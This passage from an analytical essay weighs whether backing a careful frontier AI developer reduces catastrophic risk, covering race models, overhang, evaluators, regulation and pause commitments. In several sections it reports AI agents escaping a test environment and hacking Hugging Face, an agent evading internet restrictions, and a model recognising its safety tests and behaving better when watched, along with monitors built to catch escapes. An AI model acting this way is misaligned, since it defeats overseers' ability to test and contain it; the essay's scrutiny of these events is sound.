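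Since then, training on human or AI feedback has become standard for chat assistants, and developers have extended reinforcement learning to mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. This supports Christiano's view that somebody would have done it anyway, but his claim that RLHF mattered little to profits now seems to have been true only for a short period. We can't tell from this how many weeks the early work saved.

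### Teams that trade safety for speed

Besides speeding up the race, a new competitor may make the others less careful, which in the example would raise r, the risk if an ordinary developer builds the AI. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of how this happens.

In the model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and each chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − s and otherwise succeeds, so the losers' precautions don't make it any safer.

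A team gets 1 if it wins and its AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, skill mostly decides who wins the race, and when it is small, a team can gain a lot by cutting corners.

Suppose two teams have e = 1 and μ = 1.5, and neither knows how capable either team is. A team that cuts its safety level, s, by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.01 / 1.5, or about 0.0067. Each extra win is worth s to the team, because s is also the chance that its AI avoids disaster. But the team also loses 0.005, because the cut adds a 0.01 chance of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = 0.75. At that point neither team gains by changing its safety level on its own,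 and the chance of disaster is 25%.

The general solution without information is s = μ / (en), or complete safety if that comes to 1 or more. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the cases in which each team knows only its own capability and in which everyone knows everyone's. With μ still at 1.5, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
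|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 25% | 50% | 51.9% |
| 3 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 62.5% | 63.0% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 33.3% | 29.6% |

In this model, disaster is more likely with more teams and less likely with less enmity between them. Surprisingly, the race is safest when nobody knows who is ahead. A team that knows it is weak will gamble. When every team knows how capable the others are, the leader can be only as safe as its lead allows, because beyond that the second team would gain by cutting corners to overtake it. At e = 1, the leader's safety level equals its lead. Frontier developers today can see each other's test scores, and their leads last weeks, so they are uncomfortably close to this case.

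Extra teams can reduce the risk. If capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own, a larger field makes a weak and reckless winner less likely. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 4.7% to 4.0%.

### What a careful newcomer does to the race

All the teams in the paper choose their safety levels by the same rule, so adding a team only adds another competitor. The paper leaves out the case supporters care about, in which one team stays careful whatever its rivals do. Armstrong and colleagues did not work out that case, but their assumptions are enough to do so. In the version used here, e stays at 1 and μ at 1.5, no team knows its own or its rivals' capability, and one team is fixed at complete safety while the others respond in their own interest.

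| Who is racing | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| 2 ordinary teams | 25% |
| 2 ordinary teams and 1 fully careful team | 31% |
| 1 ordinary team and 1 fully careful team | 5% |

The careful newcomer raises the total risk, even though it never causes a disaster itself. Its safety work slows it down, so it wins only about 15% of the time. Its presence also gives the ordinary teams less to lose by taking risks, and they cut their safety level from 0.75 to 0.64.

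But if the careful team replaces an ordinary one, the risk falls by four-fifths. So it matters whether support adds a team or changes one that would have existed anyway. Founders of a new company usually add one, while an engineer who makes an existing company more careful comes closer to replacing an ordinary team with a careful one. An extra team also does less harm when more teams are already racing. With three ordinary teams in the race, adding a fully careful fourth leaves the risk almost unchanged, at about 50%.

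Like the invented example, these figures are not a forecast, and the model leaves out a lot. It has no dates, so it can't estimate m. Its teams agree about how dangerous the AI is, but real developers do not. The teams also can't copy each other's safety methods, which rules out a race to the top by assumption. Readers discussing the paper in *AI arms race* suggested adding a government regulator. They also noted that some safety work might make an AI more effective, in which case a team would not have to trade one for the other. RLHF is a good example, but it also shows that safety work that helps a team win speeds up the whole field.

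### Is speed now harmless, or even useful?

Some supporters accept that they speed things up but deny that this does much harm. One of their arguments is about overhang, meaning possible progress that nobody has made yet. If developers hold back while chips get cheaper and more plentiful, whoever resumes can make a sudden jump. Christiano argued that avoiding RLHF would have had a similar effect, because people would have kept underestimating AI and then caught up abruptly. He would also rather see the first transformative AI arrive when a training run costs $10 billion than when it costs $1 billion, because at $1 billion developers could still quickly increase their spending tenfold. He thought such effects would cancel most of the benefit of slowing down in this way.

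How much they cancel depends on whether chip production continues. Global AI computing capacity is doubling every seven months, according to an Epoch AI page listed as a source in 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* If every developer stopped training larger models for 14 months while chip production continued as before, capacity would quadruple, and developers could then go straight to the scale they would have reached anyway. If computing power were all that mattered, the halt would gain no time and would make the change more abrupt.

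However, manufacturers make so many of these chips because AI developers buy them. If the halt cut demand enough that capacity only doubled in those 14 months, developers would still be seven months behind when they resumed. They would also have missed over a year of learning from large training runs. An overhang therefore cancels part of a delay, perhaps a large part. It cancels all of it only if chip production would grow just as fast without demand from AI developers, and if chips are the only limit on developers' progress.

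The overhang argument is also much stronger as a case against a general slowdown than as a case for joining the race. When one company leaves a crowded field, its rivals buy the chips it would have used, so hardly any overhang builds up. A supporter who says that rivals would immediately replace the company cannot also say that its absence would lead to a dangerous jump in capabilities later.

Christiano also argues, much as Amodei does, that time for safety work is worth more when AI is close to being dangerous than long before. He expects most useful safety work to happen when researchers have nearly dangerous systems, because only those systems will show the failures that matter, such as a model that pretends to share its developers' aims. Very little of this work was happening in 2018, so losing a week that year did little harm.

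This argument is fairly convincing for research that requires studying capable models, but less so for laws and treaties, which take years to negotiate however good the models are. One commenter also doubted that safety work would go better with more advanced AI, since reckless people would have the same tools.

Suppose the argument is right, and each lost month adds 0.05 percentage points of risk in the early years but 0.5 points in the last year before dangerous AI. Losing six months early on would add 0.3 points, well below the 1.5 points of risk that the careful developer removes in the example, so supporting that developer would still reduce risk overall. Losing six months at the end would add 3 points, twice the benefit, and the support would do more harm than good.

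Early acceleration also tends to continue, because the companies, investors and rivals that arrived in the early years are still there in the final year, and still in a hurry. A founder who means to speed up progress only early on, when losing time does less harm, has no obvious way to slow it down later.

### What a month is worth when few are left

The harm of each lost month, h, depends on how many months remain. Suppose that safety work in the time remaining would lower the risk by ten percentage points in total, with every month contributing equally. Losing one month then raises the risk by 0.5 points if twenty months are left and by 0.05 points if two hundred are left. Support breaks even at three lost months in the first case and thirty in the second. The example's h of 0.3 fits someone who expects dangerous AI in a little under three years.

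This matters most for one-off events such as a product launch. If ChatGPT brought dangerous AI forward by 12 weeks (the middle of Oliver's first range), it added about 1.4 points of risk on the short timeline and 0.14 on the long one.

If a company instead makes the whole field permanently 5% faster, it shortens a twenty-month timeline by about one month and a two-hundred-month timeline by about nine and a half. Multiplied by the harm of losing a month in each case, both come to just under half a point. The company takes fewer months off a short timeline, but losing each one does more harm. People with short timelines sometimes miss this when they say that too little time is left for one company to speed things up by much.

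### The example with m at 2 and at 12

With the other values as they were, the risk with support is 18.5% plus h × m, against 20% without it. At two months of acceleration it is 19.1%, so support lowers the risk by 0.9 points. At twelve months it is 22.1%, so support raises the risk by 2.1 points. Changing h as well gives the following:

| Months of acceleration | h = 0.05 points | h = 0.3 points | h = 0.5 points |
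|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.6% | 19.1% | 19.5% |
| 6 | 18.8% | 20.3% | 21.5% |
| 12 | 19.1% | 22.1% | 24.5% |

If support speeds up the race by two months, it helps unless each month raises the risk by more than 0.75 points. If it speeds up the race by twelve months, it helps only if each month raises the risk by less than 0.125 points.

For a company joining the field in 2026, two months is easier to defend than twelve, because the leading models are close to one another and most of the guesses are low. The founders of OpenAI and Anthropic had a weaker case for a small m, because the field had far fewer companies when they entered it. A single engineer speeds up the race by days at most, but her effect on the careful developer's chance of winning is correspondingly small.

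Even if m is two months, a small effect of the kind in the race model would cancel the 0.9-point advantage. This would happen if the careful company's presence made its rivals cut corners, raising their risk from 20% to 21.2%.

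## What a place at the frontier buys

A careful company might also make its rivals safer. Supporters say that being among the leading developers lets a company influence other companies and the law, do research on the newest models, and give warnings that the public will take seriously. In the example, most of these benefits would lower r, the risk if an ordinary developer builds the dangerous AI. A benefit counts only if it would otherwise have come later or not at all.

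### The race to the top

Amodei uses Anthropic's phrase to mean a race in which market forces push rivals to copy safer practices. He rejects the common misreading of it as a plan to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

His most concrete example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of people, many of whom came because of some responsible practice, which he calls X. When such a candidate accepts, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few candidates have done this, he writes, other companies almost always become much more interested in X. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

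This is plausible, given what developers will pay for a good researcher. But Amodei names no practice that spread this way and no company that adopted one, so outsiders can't check the story. thezvi likes the mechanism but worries that candidates may cite X to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead the rival about how much recruits care. That does little harm if X is worth copying. The more serious weakness is that candidates can only praise what they can see. A rival can win them back by publishing a policy or opening a safety team, neither of which would oblige it to hold back a dangerous model.

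### Written safety frameworks

The best-documented case of a practice spreading is the frontier safety framework, a document in which a developer sets out which dangerous abilities it will test for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and three of them (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) already had detailed policies by then, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024). Twelve companies had published frameworks by December 2025.

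METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, came up with the idea for the frameworks, and governments collected companies' promises to adopt them in Seoul. Anthropic was the first company to adopt one. That matters because a nonprofit can't adopt its own proposal, and a company's lawyers find it harder to call a policy unworkable once a competitor has one. But METR could have taken the idea to OpenAI or Google instead, so a reasonable guess is that Anthropic brought the frameworks forward by some months, perhaps a year.

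The copies are also uneven. METR compared the twelve and found that nine set conditions for halting a model's deployment and eight set conditions for halting development. Amazon's and xAI's had none for halting development. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists several Seoul signatories, including Mistral and Zhipu AI, that had still not published a framework. Anthropic itself has since weakened its promise to stop. The spread of these documents is real evidence that companies copy one another, but only weak evidence that r has fallen.

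### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with roughly an employee's access and publish what they find. On 12 September Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, pledged that OpenAI would do the same. The race to the top appeared to have worked within days.

On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over whole reports. Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October, and a week later it announced terms with METR.

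CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* and Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) set out those terms. OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* gives the fullest account of these agreements.

| | METR at Anthropic | The four organisations at OpenAI |
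|---|---|---|
| Size and length | Six people, with company computers and office space | Short pilots, such as six people from Apollo for four months and a six-week Transluce project |
| Subject | The company's risks, incidents and practices | A fixed topic for each; METR gets OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run |
| Talking to staff | Staff may share information as they would with a colleague working on alignment risk | Limited; Apollo must involve OpenAI before a substantive talk with anyone not approved in advance |
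| Off limits | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Internal Slack messages, among other things |
| Publishing | No veto; Anthropic can demand narrow redactions, which METR may publicly dispute | OpenAI can redact; Apollo needs its formal confirmation, or independent proof, to publish what staff say |

Anthropic has come close to doing what it promised, at least for METR. Its other evaluators get less, and those on the lowest of its three tiers need Anthropic's approval to publish. OpenAI has not come close. thezvi regards checking whether a company follows its own safety rules as an embedded evaluator's main job, and none of OpenAI's four projects does this.

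Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, who called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

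Without Anthropic's pledge, OpenAI would probably still have given some outsiders access, since it had been moving that way for years. METR said in an earlier post, *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, that it had worked informally with several companies but had no formal access commitments from any of them. By early 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were all giving METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. From 21 July to 11 August, a month before either pledge, OpenAI hosted one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they could see internal code and documents. They could publish only a broad summary.

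OpenAI had other reasons to act. In July its agents escaped a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In late September OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that calls for independent assessments. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI linking the November programme to that accord.

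Anthropic's example probably had its largest effect on the standard people now expect. Critics can hold OpenAI to "employee-like access" because Altman used those words when answering a competitor. That pressure may still improve the terms, but so far the programme falls short of the promise.

### Influence on law

A rule that binds every developer would lower r more reliably than imitation, and a frontier developer can help to pass one. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a California bill on frontier AI. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, its main requirements are that the largest developers publish their safety policies, disclose risk analyses, report serious incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. California enacted the bill that autumn, making the voluntary frameworks a legal duty.

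The endorsement helped because legislators constantly hear that safety rules will cripple the industry, and this company was asking for rules it would have to obey. Amodei has since said that Anthropic played a key role and argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. But some transparency law would quite likely have followed without Anthropic's help. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) recounts that Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a tougher bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and set up a working group to recommend something better. If Anthropic's support was decisive, its effect went well beyond California, since Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* finds that a federal draft closely tracks SB 53 and similar bills in New York and Illinois.

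Influence can also make the law weaker. In October 2026 Politico published a draft federal bill that Anthropic had been sharing with congressional offices. It would require developers to test their models, report on them and submit to outside evaluators, but it would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Even then, only the Department of Commerce could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge.

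Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, thought that passing the bill would leave people less protected than they already were. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, reproduces his main complaint, that the draft would take away state courts' general power to halt a dangerous model while setting an "absurdly high bar" for the federal government to do it. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" and more than other developers had offered, though weaker than a rival House bill, the FRONTIER Act. He also suggested that the drafters might have kept the shutdown power weak in good faith, because a president who disliked a particular AI company could abuse a strong one.

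Anthropic had recent cause to worry about that. In June, Washington forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. The same article reports that the company held in June that states should stay free to pass their own AI laws unless Congress passed a strong one. So the fight over the draft is largely about whether the proposed federal law is strong enough to justify limiting that freedom.

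Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered that the draft took its damage thresholds from California law and preserved state common law on liability. He promised to narrow the section on state law and to reconsider the thresholds and the rules for blocking models. His statement appears in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. A month after the leak, California used old, general law to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack as a "public nuisance" and asked a judge to make the company change its practices (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Calvin feared the draft would rule out that sort of order.

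Building frontier AI clearly gets a company access to Congress. The company's requests there depend partly on how a law would affect its own business, because any power to stop reckless developers could also be used to stop a careful one. An advocacy group has less access, but it has no models to protect. Supporters should not count legal influence as a benefit before checking which clauses the company is pushing for.

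### Research on the newest models

Supporters often share Christiano's view that safety researchers need to study models that are nearly dangerous. Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in 2025, is a good test of how much of this research requires owning the model.

The problem was that the model could often tell when it was being tested, and then behaved unusually well. In one set of tests it said so, or refused to continue, about 13% of the time. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested* reports that two outside groups, Apollo Research and the UK government's AI Security Institute, also noticed this. They needed only to put the model in test situations and read its answers.

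Anthropic then examined the model's internal activity and found patterns that represented ideas such as "fake or suspicious content". These patterns had grown stronger during training. When researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned being tested much less, and in some cases it misbehaved more. It still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness of the tests explained only part of its good behaviour. The result is valuable because it shows that a model can pass its developer's safety tests partly because it recognises them as tests.

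Outsiders could not have done the second part through a normal customer account, which gives them the model's answers but not its internal activity or saved copies from earlier in training. They could have done it if Anthropic had given them access to both, which a company can do without hiring them. They could also have studied an open-weight model, a few months behind the frontier, and learned much of the same lesson later.

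OpenAI gave the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) early access to ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for its user. CAISI's experts found two previously unknown security flaws, which they first thought were useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with a method for hijacking the agent and took control in about half of their attempts, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025). Even when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, they used public models with some of the outer safeguards relaxed, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other's AI Models*. A university team could have run most of those tests on the same terms.

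The supporters' best reply is that outsiders get access only when a developer grants it, often for a few weeks and on a narrow topic. A careful developer can study what it likes and change its next training run in response. Changing the training run lowers c, the risk from its own model, but lowers r only if the company publishes the method and its rivals use it.

### Warnings from inside

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking abilities. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) describes a "remarkable shift" in the American debate afterwards, most visibly among Trump administration officials who had spent months dismissing the national security risks of AI. This is the strongest evidence that a frontier developer can warn people in a way that outsiders can't. Researchers had predicted dangerous hacking abilities for years, but officials reacted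 when a company had actually built a model with them.

The shift had limits. President Trump was still calling appeals to slow down "negative forces" that autumn. It is also awkward to credit a company with warning about a danger it has just created. The credit is fair if another developer would soon have built a similar model and said less about it. Another developer would likely have built one soon, since the leading companies are weeks or months apart, but whether it would have said less is a guess about OpenAI's candour.

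The year's most prominent warning about AI came when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, not from a careful developer. The break-in changed the politics of AI safety more than any essay did. It is better to learn of a danger from an announcement than from an accident, provided that the announcement comes first and people act on it.

Less publicized disclosures may be just as valuable. In its 186-page risk report of August 2026, Anthropic revealed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a filter meant to catch dangerous use. The company had failed to notice the gap earlier, and outsiders could hardly have discovered it themselves. Anthropic also raised its estimate of the risk posed by misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", as rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) explains.

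In such reports, a company assesses the risks from its own AI, so someone else has to check the assessment. METR has done this using non-public material. Its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, which covers the February 2026 edition, concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. METR says its president also gave the US Senate written testimony about the Hugging Face incident. He had evidence from inside the companies without training a frontier model, though METR depends on the companies for continued access.

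### Can a company do this from second place?

If a company could get these benefits while staying just behind the leader, it might avoid some of the acceleration that comes with leading. According to a list by Calvin that thezvi reprints, Anthropic commented after the White House accord that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei's own position is milder, since he concedes in a footnote that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not leading. thezvi takes this as a reason to pursue that strategy from second or joint first place.

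The evidence supports thezvi on practices. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, midway through GPT-4's year at the top of Epoch AI's index, and two richer companies still followed. SB 53 does not seem to have needed a company in the lead either, since legislators cared that the company would have to obey the law. The Sonnet 4.5 result required Anthropic's own model, but it would have been about as informative if a rival had scored slightly higher that month.

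Warnings depend more on being at the frontier. The Mythos announcement had its effect because nobody had shown such abilities before. A follower would have reached them later, and by then the leader might have released a similar model to everyone. The example's original 1.5-point benefit also comes from building the dangerous system first, which a follower is less likely to do.

The most practical objection to aiming for second place is that a company may not be able to stay there. Customers and researchers prefer the best model, and the next one depends on their money and work. A developer that deliberately stays two months behind could end up a year behind, and its recruits might no longer have a reason to tell others about it. But the lead changes so often that Anthropic has been in second place or lower for much of its history, whatever its aim, and it claims to have had influence throughout.

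A lab that follows the frontier instead of leading might still speed up AI development more than it appears to. A close follower still buys chips, hires researchers and gives the leader a reason to hurry. It speeds up development less than a leader does mainly because it doesn't advance the best available capability itself.

### The example with rivals' risk at 19%

If the careful developer's influence lowers the rivals' risk from 20% to 19% and the other base values hold, the cases in which it builds the AI first still contribute 3.5 points. The cases in which a rival builds it first now contribute 0.75 × 19%, or 14.25 points, and six months of acceleration add 1.8. Support now lowers the total risk from 20% to 19.55%.

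Cutting the rivals' risk by one percentage point lowers the overall risk by 0.75 points, as much as avoiding two and a half months of acceleration would. The same cut in the careful developer's own risk lowers the overall risk by only 0.25 points, because that developer builds the AI first in a quarter of cases. A company in this position should therefore care three times as much about what its rivals do as about its own precautions.

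| Rivals' risk with support | Total risk with support | Acceleration at which support breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 21% | 21.05% | 2.5 months |
| 20% | 20.3% | 5 months |
| 19.6% | 20% | 6 months |
| 19% | 19.55% | 7.5 months |
| 18% | 18.8% | 10 months |

The top row allows for the possibility that a new competitor can also make the others careless. A shift of less than half a point in either direction can decide the answer, and nobody can measure r to within several points, so anyone who is confident about the sign of this effect is relying on judgement.

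The same numbers allow a rough comparison with a close follower. Suppose it has a 10% chance of building the AI first, causes three months of acceleration and keeps four-fifths of the leader's influence, so that rivals' risk falls to 19.2%. The total is 1.4 + 17.28 + 0.9, or 19.58%, practically the same as for the leader. If the follower causes six months of acceleration, as much as the leader, the total is 20.48%, and the world would be better off without the company.

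An outside organisation that lowered every developer's risk by half a point, with no acceleration, would bring the total to 19.5%, slightly better than the leader achieves with twice the influence. Groups such as METR can do as much good as a frontier developer while having less influence, but they need a developer willing to give them access.

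## Does restraint survive competition?

In the base example, the careful developer carries a 14% risk of catastrophe and its rivals carry 20%, and that gap stays the same until somebody builds the dangerous system. Real companies promised restraint when they were small and had little to give up, but they have to keep that promise now that they are rich and their rivals are close behind. OpenAI and Anthropic have both existed long enough for outsiders to compare their promises with their actions.

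### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI's 2018 charter defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions, so it said it would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

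OpenAI's charter promises that if a rival that shares its values comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing and help. This is a remarkable promise for a company to make, since OpenAI would have to give up when the goal was near. But the wording leaves OpenAI to make the hard judgements about whether a rival shares its values and how close the rival is. The charter also says that OpenAI must be at the cutting edge itself, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. A company that believes this will rarely conclude that a rival is both ahead and good enough to help.

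OpenAI was founded as a nonprofit but then needed money. Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* recounts how the company created a for-profit subsidiary in 2019 and promised Microsoft a share of future profits, capped at 100 times its investment. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the cap and the charter's promise together as safeguards. The cap was meant to keep the hope of unlimited gains from tempting the company to deploy something catastrophically dangerous.

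In late 2024 investors put another $6.6 billion into OpenAI on terms that would turn the money into debt unless the company converted to a more traditional business with no cap on profits. OpenAI reached an agreement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025 and converted. Two months later the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank completed a $41 billion investment, according to Mint. The 2024 deal is the clearest case of investors removing a safeguard, because the condition was part of its terms. OpenAI had said that it needed the profit cap and then gave it up for capital, though this doesn't show that the company became less careful with its models.

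A nonprofit foundation still controls the business, but according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year under the new structure, only two of the foundation's 11 directors are not also on the company's board. One of the two, Christiano, joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding such a director.

OpenAI's promise to step aside faded more quietly. Euronews (2026) noticed that the new principles OpenAI published in April 2026 no longer mentioned it. In the same document, *Our principles*, OpenAI committed to being transparent about when, how and why its principles change. The 2018 charter, which contains the promise, was still on the company's website in June, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI has withdrawn the promise or just stopped mentioning it, and no rival could safely rely on it while that is unclear.

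### Anthropic's promise to pause

Zarkesh, who worked at Anthropic from October 2024 until about August 2026, says the company was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see progress towards recursive self-improvement as desirable. According to *My understanding of Anthropic strategy*, an early forum post, the company chose to stay near the frontier because nobody had a better plan for alignment than experimenting on state-of-the-art models, and it accepted that this might add to the competition.

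Critics questioned early on whether Anthropic would resist pressure to move faster. In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, his notes on the company's statement of its strategy, Matuschak complained that the statement never discussed anyone's incentives. He wrote that the founders, funders and staff would all face enormous pressure to accelerate, and that a claim that they would resist it needed a lot more argument.

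Anthropic had two answers to this. One was a plan to hand control of its board to outside experts with a limited financial interest in its success, which Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described in July 2023. The other was the Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, the first safety framework of a kind that other developers later copied. It committed Anthropic to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe.

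The policy sorted models into levels. According to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025), which draws on reporting by Bloomberg, a level 2 model might give instructions for making a biological weapon, but none more reliable or detailed than an internet search would find. A level 3 model could seriously help someone with basic technical knowledge. If the precautions for level 3 were not ready, Anthropic had to weaken the model or postpone its release.

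The policy had a small test in February 2025, when Anthropic's safety staff warned Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to be released, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were hurrying to release their own models, and he was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He told the team to take the time it needed. After almost a week of tests, they concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it. The procedure worked, but Amodei called even that short delay painful, so the episode is weak evidence of what he would have done if the tests had confirmed the staff's fears.

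A year later Anthropic removed the commitment. Version 3 of the policy, from February 2026, replaced it with "Frontier Safety Roadmaps", goals that the company publishes and grades itself against. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post on a software blog, points out that Anthropic made the commitment when it was worth around $4 billion, still had it at $183 billion, and dropped it at $380 billion. The blogger admits that this does not show that the money caused the change.

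Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave a different reason. He told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", because the world is no safer if one company pauses while the rest keep racing. This reasoning is sound, and it also justified founding the company, but it already applied in 2023, when Anthropic had competitors too. The commitment to pause was worth making because those competitors might one day tempt the company to carry on. If it lapses whenever rivals are close, it gives no protection in the situation it was written for.

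Anthropic's next pledge, in June 2026, was to slow down only if every rival did the same.

### The pauses of 2026

Both companies nevertheless paused work repeatedly that year, mostly after attacks by their own models. Altman said the July break-in at Hugging Face was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and that it forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In August OpenAI said it had paused for two weeks the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. At the end of that month, Anthropic said it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

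OpenAI and Anthropic also added controls. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert its safety staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity and pause the model if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment and ends the task. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and, starting in April, moved about 150 product engineers to security.

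On 20 September an OpenAI agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions, and the company said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had better safeguards. On 28 September OpenAI halted the rollout of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns that its own researchers had raised, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

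OpenAI gave up the release of a flagship model in the middle of a race, which is better evidence of restraint than anything in its charter. But the delay was not very long. thezvi's *AI #196* notes that the company had released successors, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2, by 26 November. OpenAI also decided when each pause should begin and end. All of this restraint followed accidents or warnings from staff, so it is little evidence of whether a company will stop before the first serious accident, and if that accident is a catastrophe, pausing afterwards will be useless.

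### Two lists of conduct

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, the policy advocate who had criticised Anthropic's draft bill, published nine examples of the company's conduct over the past year and asked what kind of company it really was. Amodei replied at length, and thezvi reprints the exchange, which is summarised below.

| What Calvin listed | Amodei's answer |
|---|---|
| A team designing Anthropic's own chips; deals for $500 billion of computing power; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; massive use of computing power to speed up AI research | Ordinary business, from before his call to pace the frontier |
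| Version 3 of the scaling policy; a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework" with nothing binding on the use of models inside the company | Changes that Anthropic needed for flexibility |
| A letter telling Congress that a misconfigured test, not misaligned goals, explained Claude's hacking of outsiders; the remark about safety from second place; the draft bill | He takes responsibility and agrees that Anthropic could have handled these better |

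Amodei answered with a list of his own, made up of decisions that he says cost Anthropic a lot of money or goodwill and made AI safer:

- It backed the California law SB 53 when AI regulation was very unpopular.
- It runs biological filters so strict that biologists joke about them and competitors use them as a selling point against Claude.
- It had models of the Mythos class in February and held them back from general release until June, while selected partners used them to strengthen their defences.
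- He called in June for the government to have the power to block model releases.
- It took a public stand against the Department of War in February that could have seriously damaged the company.
- It supports export controls on chips, which annoys business partners on whom it depends, and it refuses to sell to companies under Chinese control.
- It publishes long reports on the risks of its own models.
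- It gave 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Amodei thinks these far outweigh Calvin's examples. thezvi accepts they were expensive, but suspects that other considerations left Anthropic no real choice in several cases.

Calvin's first four examples are about how fast Anthropic is going, while Amodei's are about misuse, law and national security. Of Amodei's examples, only the Mythos delay held back a new capability, and Anthropic delayed only its release. Amodei does not say that the company stopped using the model for its own research. His list is therefore fairly good evidence that Anthropic will give up revenue for safety, but much weaker evidence that it will slow its own research, which is what a pause commitment is for.

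### Six weeks and fourteen days

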